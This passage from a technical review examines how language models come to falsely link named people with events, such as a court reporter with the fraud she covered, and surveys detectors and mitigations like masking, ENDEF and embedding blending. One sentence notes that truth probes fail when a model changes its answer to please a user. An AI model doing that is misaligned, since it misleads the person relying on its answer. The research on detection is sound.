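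A learned causal link doesn't always override the prompt. GPT-4o accepted 87 percent of a sample of ConceptNet relations when asked about them without context, but 34.6 percent when the prompt included a scenario in which the cause should not have its usual effect, such as light rain in a city with good drainage.

This is good evidence that frequency helps with general knowledge, but much weaker evidence about news. Feng and colleagues began with relations that experts or databases already listed as causal and mostly compared them with their reversals, such as "lung cancer causes smoking", which hardly anyone writes. A newspaper is more likely to connect two events that merely happened close together, like the mayor's first day and the rise in crime, and the study didn't count claims of that kind.

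General relations are also reported by many independent writers. Thousands of people have written about smoking and cancer, and their errors may partly cancel out. But a claim about one arrest may come from a single reporter, and copies of that report add to the co-occurrence count without adding evidence.

### From events to people

None of these experiments on causes tests whether a model attributes one person's act to another named person. Joshi and colleagues used numbered events, and Yamin and colleagues used general happenings such as fatigue and accidents. The headline study, the pill study and the corpus counts concern variables. Some headlines named celebrities, but only as part of a variable, such as the number of films with Will Smith. These results can help explain why a model would state that Keller's report caused an arrest. To state that she committed the fraud, the model must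 also give her another person's role.

Word order might help turn co-occurrence into a claim of cause. A byline usually appears above the article, so a court reporter's name usually comes before the crimes she covers. English sentences about crime also tend to name the perpetrator first. If a model learns the order of a name and a crime the way Llama 2 learned the order of numbered events, the byline of a reporter named Keller would make "Keller defrauded investors" more likely than a sentence in which her name comes last. This is speculation, but the two orders can be compared in real text, because some newspapers print the writer's name at the end of the article.

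## Detecting a false association in a trained model

If a model is about to state falsely that Anna Keller defrauded investors, a detector should ideally catch the statement before anyone reads it. The most convenient detectors use only signals from the model itself, such as its confidence or internal state. They can work only if these signals differ between true and false answers, and the difference seems to be small when the false answer comes from a false association.

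### How a model recalls a fact

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, a list of numbers, and attention adds information from the states of earlier tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early layers add attributes to the name's hidden state. Middle layers pass this information to the hidden state of the prompt's last word, which already contains the relation "is owned by". Late layers then select the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

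Geva and colleagues found these steps by blocking parts of the model's calculation. When they blocked information from the name from reaching the last word in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking information from the other words in the prompt reduced it by 35 to 45 percent.

They also converted the name's hidden state into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Those words occur near the name but aren't necessarily facts about it. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Keller's hidden state could likewise contain both "fraud" and "reporter", and the later steps would determine which one reached the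 answer.

### Errors that depend on the name

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether wrong answers go through the same steps. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears with Chicago. A model can use this link to answer falsely that he was born there, and also to answer that he studied there, which they present as correct. The second answer is also a false association, because Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere. A model that has learned nothing about a person may instead name a city that has no link to them.

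The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 prompts about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, an open database. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name and compared the model's probabilities for the next word before (P) and after (Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much blocking the name changes the model's likely words. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of likely words don't overlap. Cheang and colleagues called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and called the remaining errors unassociated.

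LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16 percent of its errors were associated. The threshold is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. An error can therefore depend partly on the name and still count as unassociated. The test also doesn't show that the training text often mentions the wrong father or spouse near the person's name, since the researchers didn't search that text.

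Associated errors were more common for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1 percent of all answers were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. Among those with the most page views, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. Page views, like Wikipedia counts, are a poor guide to how often newspapers print a reporter's name.

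Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The sorting method guaranteed that associated errors would depend on attention to the name, so Cheang and colleagues also disrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last word. Both disruptions affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. By layer 25, the last word's hidden states differed greatly between prompts in both groups, with an average similarity of about 0.2. The average for unassociated errors was still about 0.5, probably because little information about the individual had reached the last word and the prompts shared the same wording.

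### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives each detector's AUROC for LLaMA. The first three detectors are classifiers that the researchers trained on the model's internal signals, using the same kind of error as in the test.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
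| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The detectors seem to measure whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether what it recalls is true. Unassociated errors are easy to spot because they involve little recall. But an associated error involves about as much recall as a correct answer, so the model's confidence does not help to detect it. This is consistent with how the detectors failed in the experiment with planted surnames.

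Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors paired with refusals, LLaMA refused 82 percent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it refused only 28 percent of the questions that had led to associated errors, compared with 29.5 percent of those it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them to just 33 percent.

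Other researchers argue that models do represent truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises earlier work that found a "truth direction" in the space of hidden states, along which true and false statements separate. Some of that work found the separation even when the model gave the wrong answer. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) likewise found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers.

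*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how training could produce a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, a model can predict the next statement better by telling the two apart. The paper's small one-layer model memorised individual facts first and learned to separate true from false later.

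In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. A classifier trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts or facts within fiction, generally worked on the other four. It did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to please a user, but a classifier trained on all the kinds together did well on each. They conclude that some directions in the hidden states represent truth in general and others are specific to a subject. Shifting the hidden states along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction when it answers.

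These findings are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues if a truth direction marks whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned. Ying and colleagues' false factual statements contradict common knowledge, such as the boiling point of water. The statement that Keller committed fraud might not contradict anything the model has learned, so it could register as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation by finding that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact. Better training data for the classifier may not be enough, because Cheang and colleagues trained theirs on associated errors and the best reached only 0.69.

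In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To sort the errors, they asked each question in up to 30 wordings, and called an error a confabulation if no wording produced the right answer and the model never expressed doubt. Among methods based on uncertainty, those that used internal states detected confabulations best. These methods may have done well by detecting missing facts rather than firmly learned false ones, because a confabulation can come from either, and Cheang and colleagues had already found that internal states reveal missing facts well.

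Most of these confabulations disappeared when Kim and colleagues gave the model the option of answering "I don't know", and their share of all errors fell from 36 to 4 percent. On average, the seven uncertainty-based methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. They gave their highest scores to answers that already expressed uncertainty, which are the answers for which readers least need a detector.

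### Features that go with errors

A classifier trained on whole hidden states doesn't show what it has learned to detect. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning. The autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features, about 30 of which are active at a time.

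They first located the layers where wrong answers move furthest away from the average correct answer, which were layers 23 to 35. They then scored each feature:

C = activation × (push towards the wrong word − push towards the right word)

A high score means the feature favours the wrong word over the right one. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the 100 highest-ranked features. It reached an AUROC of 0.929 on held-out answers from HaluEval, a collection of correct and false answers, and 0.804 on TriviaQA, which they hadn't used for training. The best rival method scored 0.844 and 0.789, so most of the classifier's advantage disappeared on TriviaQA.

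One feature was active when the model confused Nikola Tesla with Thomas Edison or Isaac Newton with Albert Einstein. Another was active when it swapped J. R. R. Tolkien and J. K. Rowling. These look like false associations between people who appear in similar texts, much as a reporter and a defendant do. But the researchers selected features whose strongest activations came from wrong answers, and they left for later work any experiments that change the features. They also tested only one model and didn't separate associated from unassociated errors, so the 0.804 result could come mainly from errors that simpler detectors also catch.

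### Removing the most influential keyword

Tong and colleagues designed a detector for cases in which a misleading phrase outweighs knowledge that the model has. It works as follows:

1. The program takes the model's answer and a rival answer, such as the other scientist named in the question. It calculates a margin m, the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rival.
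2. It divides the question into two-word pieces and blanks out each in turn. The effect of a piece is u = m(full question) − m(question with the piece blanked out), so a positive u means that the piece supports the chosen answer.
3. It deletes the piece with the largest effect in either direction, scores the same two answers again and repeats the search on the shortened question.
4. A classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong uses these changes, together with some hidden states, to estimate whether the original answer was correct.

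In one question, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Without the phrase "received an honorary doctorate", the margin was −0.33, so the model preferred Hawking. In another, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka by a margin of 1.63. Removing the most influential phrase, which was about a Canada Gairdner award, left him ahead by only 0.01. Tong and colleagues expect that removing an influential phrase will generally correct a wrong answer but only bring a right answer close to a tie.

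The table shows the detector's AUROC for three models. "Facts known" means the model answered correctly when asked about the necessary facts separately. For the last row, the researchers trained the detector only on scientists.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.739 | 0.720 |
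| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP, questions about a passage | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K, mathematical problems | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |
| Athletes, musicians and buildings | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.848 |

On the ScientistQA questions whose facts Llama had learned, the best detector based only on hidden states scored 0.730, and one that compares repeated answers scored 0.593. A model's hidden states may therefore not reveal an error clearly, even when the model has learned the facts that would expose it. The hidden-state detector's score rose to 0.904 when questions about the same scientist could appear in both the training and test sets, while the keyword detector gained less than one point. High scores for hidden-state detectors can thus come partly from training on questions about the people in the test.

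The TriviaQA result doesn't fit the explanation very well. Misleading phrases caused few of the errors on TriviaQA, yet the detector did better there than on ScientistQA. The hidden states may account for some of this, since the best detector based only on them scored 0.873 on TriviaQA. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the detector works by uncovering a suppressed right answer.

The full method requires a rival answer, which DROP and GSM8K don't supply, so another language model had to write one. Tong and colleagues tried a version that tracks only the chosen answer. On ScientistQA questions with known facts, its AUROC was 0.866 for Llama, 0.736 for Mistral and 0.758 for Qwen. The full method is also slow because it tests every piece of the question twice. Screening the pieces first cut the number of tests for Llama by 36 to 47 percent and lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.007.

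For the question "Who is Anna Keller?", the program would have to generate a competing answer, such as "a reporter". The most influential keyword would almost certainly be her name, and deleting it would leave the question without a subject. The method works better on a longer question, such as one that mentions both her newspaper and a fraud trial, but even then it works only if the model has learned that she is a reporter.

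### Searching the training text

A corpus search doesn't depend on signals from the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from the open model OLMo with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text. The tool's index sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, as in a dictionary. For each token of the answer, the tool finds where the answer from that token onward would fall in the index. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match, so a single lookup is enough. Because the lookups run in parallel, tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

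The program keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the matching pages and judge their sources. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused or supports the answer.

OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches between a model's output and its training text before highlighting them, so a highlighted accusation may not exist anywhere in the training text. For example, "Anna Keller was" from one article and "was convicted of fraud" from another could be highlighted as the single sentence "Anna Keller was convicted of fraud". *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) adapts the method to measure how much models memorise, and merges matches only if the combined passage also occurs in the training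 text.

A model can form a false association even if no article made the accusation, so a search of the training text may find no matching sentence. If a search for Keller's name returns hundreds of fraud stories with her byline and none that accuses her, the co-occurrence of her name with fraud is a plausible cause. Someone still has to read the articles, so this method is better suited to investigating a complaint than to checking every answer. The tool also works with Olmo 3, released in November 2025, according to the announcement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Outsiders can't run the same search for Copilot or AI Overviews, because the companies that trained the underlying models don't publish the training text.

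Developers could also turn the counts into an automatic detector. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses the frequency of word sequences in RedPajama, a public training corpus, as a signal of error. Like the co-occurrence counts of Ni and colleagues, this signal could make a false statement look true because its wording is common. Some errors may also have no source in the original corpus, so a search of news and web text would miss them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), as its title indicates, concerns false statements that a model generates and then memorises in later training.

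### Checking against a source

If a reliable document about the person is available, a program can check the answer against it. Tong and colleagues tested this by giving the scientists' full profiles to MiniCheck, an existing fact-checking model. They scored each answer by how well the profiles supported the chosen scientist, minus the support for the rival. The AUROC was 0.926 on questions whose facts Llama knew and 0.987 on all ScientistQA questions, both higher than the keyword detector's. When MiniCheck assessed only the chosen answer, the scores fell to 0.717 and 0.809, so including a rival answer helps here too.

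A false association is harder to check for a court reporter such as Bernklau than for a scientist with a Wikipedia profile. A search for his name would return many of his own trial reports, and a checker that misread the byline could take them as evidence for the accusation. For the witness named in one article, the only available source may be the article that created the false association.

### What each method requires

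An outsider who tests Copilot can only repeat the question, reword it or look for sources. The companies that train and run Copilot's models could also examine the models' internal states and training text. But detectors that read internal states can still miss the same firmly learned errors as detectors that only compare answers. The most direct way to catch such errors is to check the answer against a reliable outside source, but there may not be one for a private person.

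| Method | What it needs | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The model's word probabilities | Confident errors, including associated ones |
| Agreement among answers | Several answers to the same question | Errors that the model repeats |
| Hidden-state classifier | Internal states and answers marked right or wrong | Associated errors |
| HalluSAE | Internal states, marked answers and a sparse autoencoder for the model | Unknown, because the test didn't separate kinds of error |
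| Keyword removal | Internal states, marked answers and preferably a rival answer | Firmly learned falsehoods and errors in calculation |
| Corpus search | The full training text and someone to read the results | Accusations that no document states, unless the reader also searches for the name |
| Source check | A reliable document about the person | Errors about people with no such document, and misreadings by the checker |

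## Trials of methods that reduce false associations

If a detector or a complaint reveals that a model links Anna Keller with fraud, a developer could change the text the model trains on, the way it trains, or what happens when someone uses it. Researchers have mostly tried methods that act during training on small models, often ones that only sort articles into two groups. With large commercial models, they have mostly changed the text given to the model rather than the model itself. All these methods have to account for the true information that names also carry.

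### Hiding names from a fake-news detector

The simplest remedy is masking, which deletes names or replaces them with neutral labels. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, tried it on a program that classifies news as real or fake. They first searched four datasets for phrases that tended to go with one label, using a measure called local mutual information:

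LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) · log [p(label | phrase) / p(label)]

The logarithm is the PMI of the phrase and the label. Multiplying it by how often the two appear together keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. In a set of social media posts about COVID-19, 98 percent of the occurrences of "donald trump" and all occurrences of "bill gates" were in posts labeled "fake". In headlines from 2007 to 2015, the figure for "barack obama" was 69 percent. Even if all the labels are correct, a program that learns from them could label any story about these men as fake.

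The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on the original texts and on five masked versions. In one version, they deleted every name of a person, organisation or place, and in another they replaced each name with its type. For the other three, they looked people up in Wikidata and replaced each name with the person's office or, failing that, occupation, so Obama in 2015 and Trump in 2020 each became "President of the United States". The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the combinations.

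| Trained on | Tested on | Names kept | All names deleted | People replaced with office or occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 2007–2015 | New headlines from the same set | 68.1 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Headlines, 2007–2015 | COVID-19 posts | 53.0 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Celebrity news | COVID-19 posts | 58.3 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| COVID-19 posts | Headlines, 2007–2015 | 54.2 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Headlines, 2007–2015 | Celebrity news | 66.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

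Replacing people's names with their office or occupation improved accuracy in nine of the twelve tests in which the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The three tests without an improvement were all on celebrity news, where people seldom hold the offices and occupations common in the other datasets. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, names usually helped a little, and replacing them this way lowered accuracy by up to 3 points.

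If a developer masked every name in Keller's archive before training a model on it, the model could no longer link her with fraud, because her byline would read "PERSON". But a sentence that introduced her as a court reporter would also begin with "PERSON", so the model couldn't learn her profession or anything else about her. Masking might be worth that loss for the witness named in one article, but not for a head of government. The Wikidata version would replace Keller's byline with "journalist", so a model would learn that journalists write about fraud but still nothing about her. A local reporter may also have no Wikidata entry.

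Murayama and colleagues masked names only in the fine-tuning text. BERT had already trained on unmasked text, so their experiment doesn't show what masking would do in pretraining.

### Hiding company names from a chatbot

Masking can also be applied to the text that a trained model reads. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. They expected the company's name to interfere in two ways. One was look-ahead bias, in which the model has learned from later articles what the shares did next. The other was a form of entity bias they call the distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of the company affects how it interprets the headline. They used a program to replace the names of the company and its products, such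 as the iPhone, with "Blahblahblah".

To compare the two sets of answers, they simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for one day. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent). GPT-3.5's training text ends in September 2021.

| Headlines | Period | Names kept | Names masked | p-value of the difference |
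|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Company names should have helped in the earlier period, when the model might have learned the outcome, but masking them gave higher returns. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction by the names hurt returns more than look-ahead bias helped them. Only one of the four differences is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so the evidence for masking is only suggestive. In one example, a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars. GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan when the headline included the company's name, but good news when the name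 was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6 percent at first, and the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have linked Allergan with the collapse, much as it might link a person with a later scandal.

Cuccarese (2026) applied the same idea to Claude in *Epistemic Blinding*. For each of four cancers, Claude ranked the 20 most promising drug targets among 100 genes from a table of measurements, once with the genes' names and once with codes such as "Gene_088". On average, 16 percent of the top 20 changed. When Claude ranked S&P 500 companies by their financial figures, about 35 percent of the top 20 changed. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can rank identical input differently in two sessions.

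KRAS, the best-known gene, ranked first under its own name and fifth under a code. Claude justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs that act on KRAS. The table didn't mention these drugs, but someone looking for a treatment would want to know about them. Both versions of the ranking recovered the same number of targets that already have approved drugs. Cuccarese therefore claims only that comparing the two versions shows how much the names contributed, not that masking gives better answers.

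### Names that a model can guess

A model may still recognise the subject of a text after the names are masked. A Universidad de Chile seminar abstract describes a stricter procedure, entity neutering, in which a language model masks the names and rephrases the text until a second model can no longer recognise the company. The researchers applied this to more than 500,000 financial news articles and report that models could then identify the company no more often than chance. Among the articles whose company was not identified, the sentiment of the original and neutered texts agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

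Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that this method worked much less well on longer texts. They gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's earnings call, neutered in this way. The model correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the quarter and year of the call from phrases about backlogs, design centres and a large order. In other masked transcripts, it recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time.

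Fame probably explains part of the gap. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) masked calls by a much wider range of American companies. GPT-4o-mini still identified 67 percent of the companies after a simple program had replaced the names, numbers and dates with labels, and 9 percent after neutering. Similarly, masking might protect an obscure witness quite well, but a model could probably recognise a defendant in a famous trial from the details of the crime.

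### The information that masking removes

Wu and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of masking. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs is bad news for a struggling retailer but may be good news for a profitable technology company that is reorganising, and the two announcements look the same once the name and number are masked.

GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 calls and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would lower the company's credit rating within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training text ends, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes. With the original text, an increase of one standard deviation in the model's score was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. With the two kinds of masking, the figures were 4.7 and 4.9 points. Scores from masked text added no detectable information to those from the original. Results were much the same with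 GPT-4o and o3-mini, and in a separate test on news headlines.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues had the model assess ten kinds of credit risk in each call and quote a passage for each. About 41 percent of the loss occurred because masking removed the evidence or led the model to cite a different passage. The rest occurred because the model cited the same passage but rated it differently. A name can therefore affect how a model interprets a whole sentence. Entity bias works the same way, and masking removes the helpful influence along with the harmful one.

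Glasserman and Lin masked one company and its products, while Wu and colleagues also masked numbers, dates, places and other names. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. When Wu and colleagues restored either the numbers or the names of people and organisations, they recovered much of the lost information. Their models are also newer and may make better use of the information in a name.

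Researchers continue to mask names despite this drawback. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) describes hiding the company's name and the predicted share price in analysts' reports before a model scores the reports. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing names with similar ones from other texts, so that the article still looks ordinary. In a news corpus, that could move the false association to someone else. If a program replaced Keller's byline with another real reporter's name, a model could learn to link that reporter with the fraud.

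### Separating the name from the rest of the story

A developer can also leave the names in the training text and limit what the model learns from them. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, designed such a method, ENDEF, for fake-news detectors. They started from counts in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network:

| Name | Posts, 2010–2017 | Fake (%) | Posts, 2018 | Fake (%) |
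|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | 158 | 69 | 51 | 8 |
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3 | 144 | 67 |
| McDonald's | 24 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0 | 95 | 89 |

A detector that learned from the earlier posts that stories about Trump are true would be wrong about most of those from 2018. ENDEF therefore trains two models side by side. One receives only the names in a post and produces a score r_E. The other receives the whole text and produces a score r_P. During training, their combined prediction is:

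ŷ = σ(α · r_P + (1 − α) · r_E)

The function σ turns a score into the probability that the post is fake, and α, set to 0.8, controls the weight of each score. The training penalty is −log of the probability given to the right label, plus 0.2 times the same penalty for the names-only model. Because the names-only model already accounts for the link between Messi and true stories, the full-text model lowers the penalty less by learning it too. In use, ENDEF discards the names-only model and predicts σ(r_P).

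Suppose a fake story about Messi gets r_P = 1 for its sensational style and r_E = −3 for his name. The combined score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which gives a 55 percent probability that the story is fake. Without the names-only score, r_E, the probability is 73 percent.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on stories newer than any in the training set. For Weibo, they trained on 10,221 posts from 2010 to 2017 and tested on 3,711 from 2018. For GossipCop, a set of celebrity news in English, they trained on 7,063 articles from 2000 to 2017 and tested on 2,359 from 2018. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for real and fake news.

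| Detector | Weibo | Weibo, with ENDEF | GossipCop | GossipCop, with ENDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| EANN | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| BERT | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.797 |
| MDFEND | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| BERT-Emo | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.801 |

The gains are consistent but small, at 0.03 or less. Zhu and colleagues also randomly deleted or masked words and names during training, which may account for part of the gains. On ten months of data from a working Chinese detection system, the same score rose by 0.6 to 2.6 percent of its previous value. The best version then went into use in that system, where it handles thousands of suspicious stories a day.

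ENDEF preserves more information than masking because the full-text model still receives the names and can use them to interpret the story. For the same reason, that model can still learn some of the bias. The method also needs a story to assess. The question "Who is Anna Keller?" contains little besides her name, so removing the name's contribution would leave almost nothing to answer from.

### Blending similar names

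Wang and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 about Bill Gates's visit to Microsoft Building 99, looked for a compromise between keeping a name and deleting it. They represent the problem as a causal graph in which both the text and the names influence the answer. The names and the text are also related, either because the writer had the person in mind when choosing the words or because the words determined which name appears. Statistical methods can't distinguish these two directions, but the adjustment formula that Elazar and colleagues applied to counts works for both. It averages the answer over the names that could have appeared in the text, weighted by how common each is. To approximate this average with little computation, the researchers change a name's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. They find the three nearest embeddings and blend them with the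 original by taking weighted averages of all four. During training, the model receives a randomly chosen blend in place of the name, and in use it receives the blend at the centre of the possible ones. A blend of Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos should still represent a person in the technology business, but not specifically the founder of Microsoft.

The researchers tried this on RoBERTa for identifying the relation between two entities in a sentence, and on SpanBERT for answering questions about a passage. In the table, "swapped" marks results on texts with replaced names. The first two columns give F1, and the last two give the percentage of exactly correct answers.

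| Training | Relations | Relations, swapped | Questions | Questions, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.711 | 0.623 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Names masked | 0.614 | 0.619 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Names replaced at random | 0.666 | 0.658 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| CoRE | 0.713 | 0.612 | not tested | not tested |
| Names blended | 0.708 | 0.680 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Blending gave the best results on swapped names and only slightly lowered results on the original ones. Masking was worse than doing nothing in all four columns. CoRE, which had greatly improved LUKE's results in another name-swapping test, slightly lowered RoBERTa's in this one. Wang and colleagues explain that CoRE's designers intended it for data in which every relation is equally common.

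Outsiders can't change the embeddings inside a commercial model, so the researchers also wrote a version for prompts. A program replaces each name with a placeholder, prompts the model for two similar names, and adds a line such as "Assume subject_entity can be any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos, and Steve Jobs". They tested it on GPT-3.5 with passages that contradicted what the model had learned. The share of exactly correct answers was up to 20.5 percentage points higher than with the best other prompt.

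When Wang and colleagues left out the line that defines the placeholders, GPT-3.5 stopped giving remembered answers altogether, but its F1 on relations fell from 0.718 to 0.379. The drop directly measures how much useful information the names had carried. The definition, which lists similar names, restores much of that information if those names are well chosen. If a model that has learned to associate Keller with fraud chooses them, it might list two convicted fraudsters as similar to her. Wang and colleagues note that the names could come from a database instead.

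### Training a summariser on disturbed text

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to stop summarising models from inventing nationalities, the error that Ladhak and colleagues had found in BART. Their method isn't specific to names. One half of the model, the encoder, converts an article into a list of numbers e, and the other half, the decoder, writes the summary from it. During training, a program changes those numbers slightly in the direction that most harms the summary:

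e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

Here L is the training penalty, ∂L/∂e is the rate at which the penalty changes with each number in e, and ε is the size of the change made to e. The model then has to produce the correct summary from the changed version, e′. This training is meant to make the model react less to small differences in its input, including a different name.

The table gives the percentage of summaries with a wrong nationality, by the origin of the inserted name. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, and higher is better. Back-translation is a simpler remedy that adds copies of the training articles translated into German and back.

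| Model | Americas | Asia | Africa | Europe | All | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.84 | 13.41 | 0.92 | 7.55 | 5.61 | 43.45 |
| BART, back-translation | 1.08 | 8.69 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 3.96 | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.40 | 4.42 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 37.86 |

AdvSumm cut BART's errors by more than two thirds but barely changed the number made by Flan-T5, which was low to begin with. ROUGE-1 fell by 3.4 points for BART and 2.1 for Flan-T5, although Gupta and colleagues state that the method doesn't compromise quality. In a test on political news, raising ε, the strength of the disturbance, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered Flan-T5's ROUGE-1 from 41.07 to 14.52.

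The method leaves names in the article, so a summary can still include who did what. But it can't distinguish small changes that should matter, such as replacing "reported" with "committed", from those that shouldn't. Both models are old and fairly small, and Gupta and colleagues leave adapting the method to the design most current chatbots use for later work.

### Teaching the fact instead of the word pair

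Hiding or weakening a name does not teach a model that Keller is a reporter. Zhang and colleagues, who invented the city of Copperton, tried to strengthen true associations. They first looked for where a fine-tuned model stores what it has learned. Starting from one end of the network, they restored one layer after another to its state before fine-tuning and noted when the model's answers got worse.

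When the model had trained on plain statements, its answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers. Its answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of layers, and resetting the middle layers did not affect those answers. When the model had trained on indirect text, its answers to both kinds of question depended on the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence is stored mainly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

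Their indirect text gives each thing a temporary attribute. To teach that Paris is the capital of France, a passage states that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green. Co-occurrence doesn't show which city is the capital, so the model has to work it out from the colors. The researchers also tried this with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that required several facts in a row, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 scored 27.4 percent before fine-tuning, 61.3 percent after training on plain statements and 74.6 percent after training on indirect text. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 49.7, 77.9 and 85.7 percent. Training on indirect text lowered scores on simple questions by less than 1 point.

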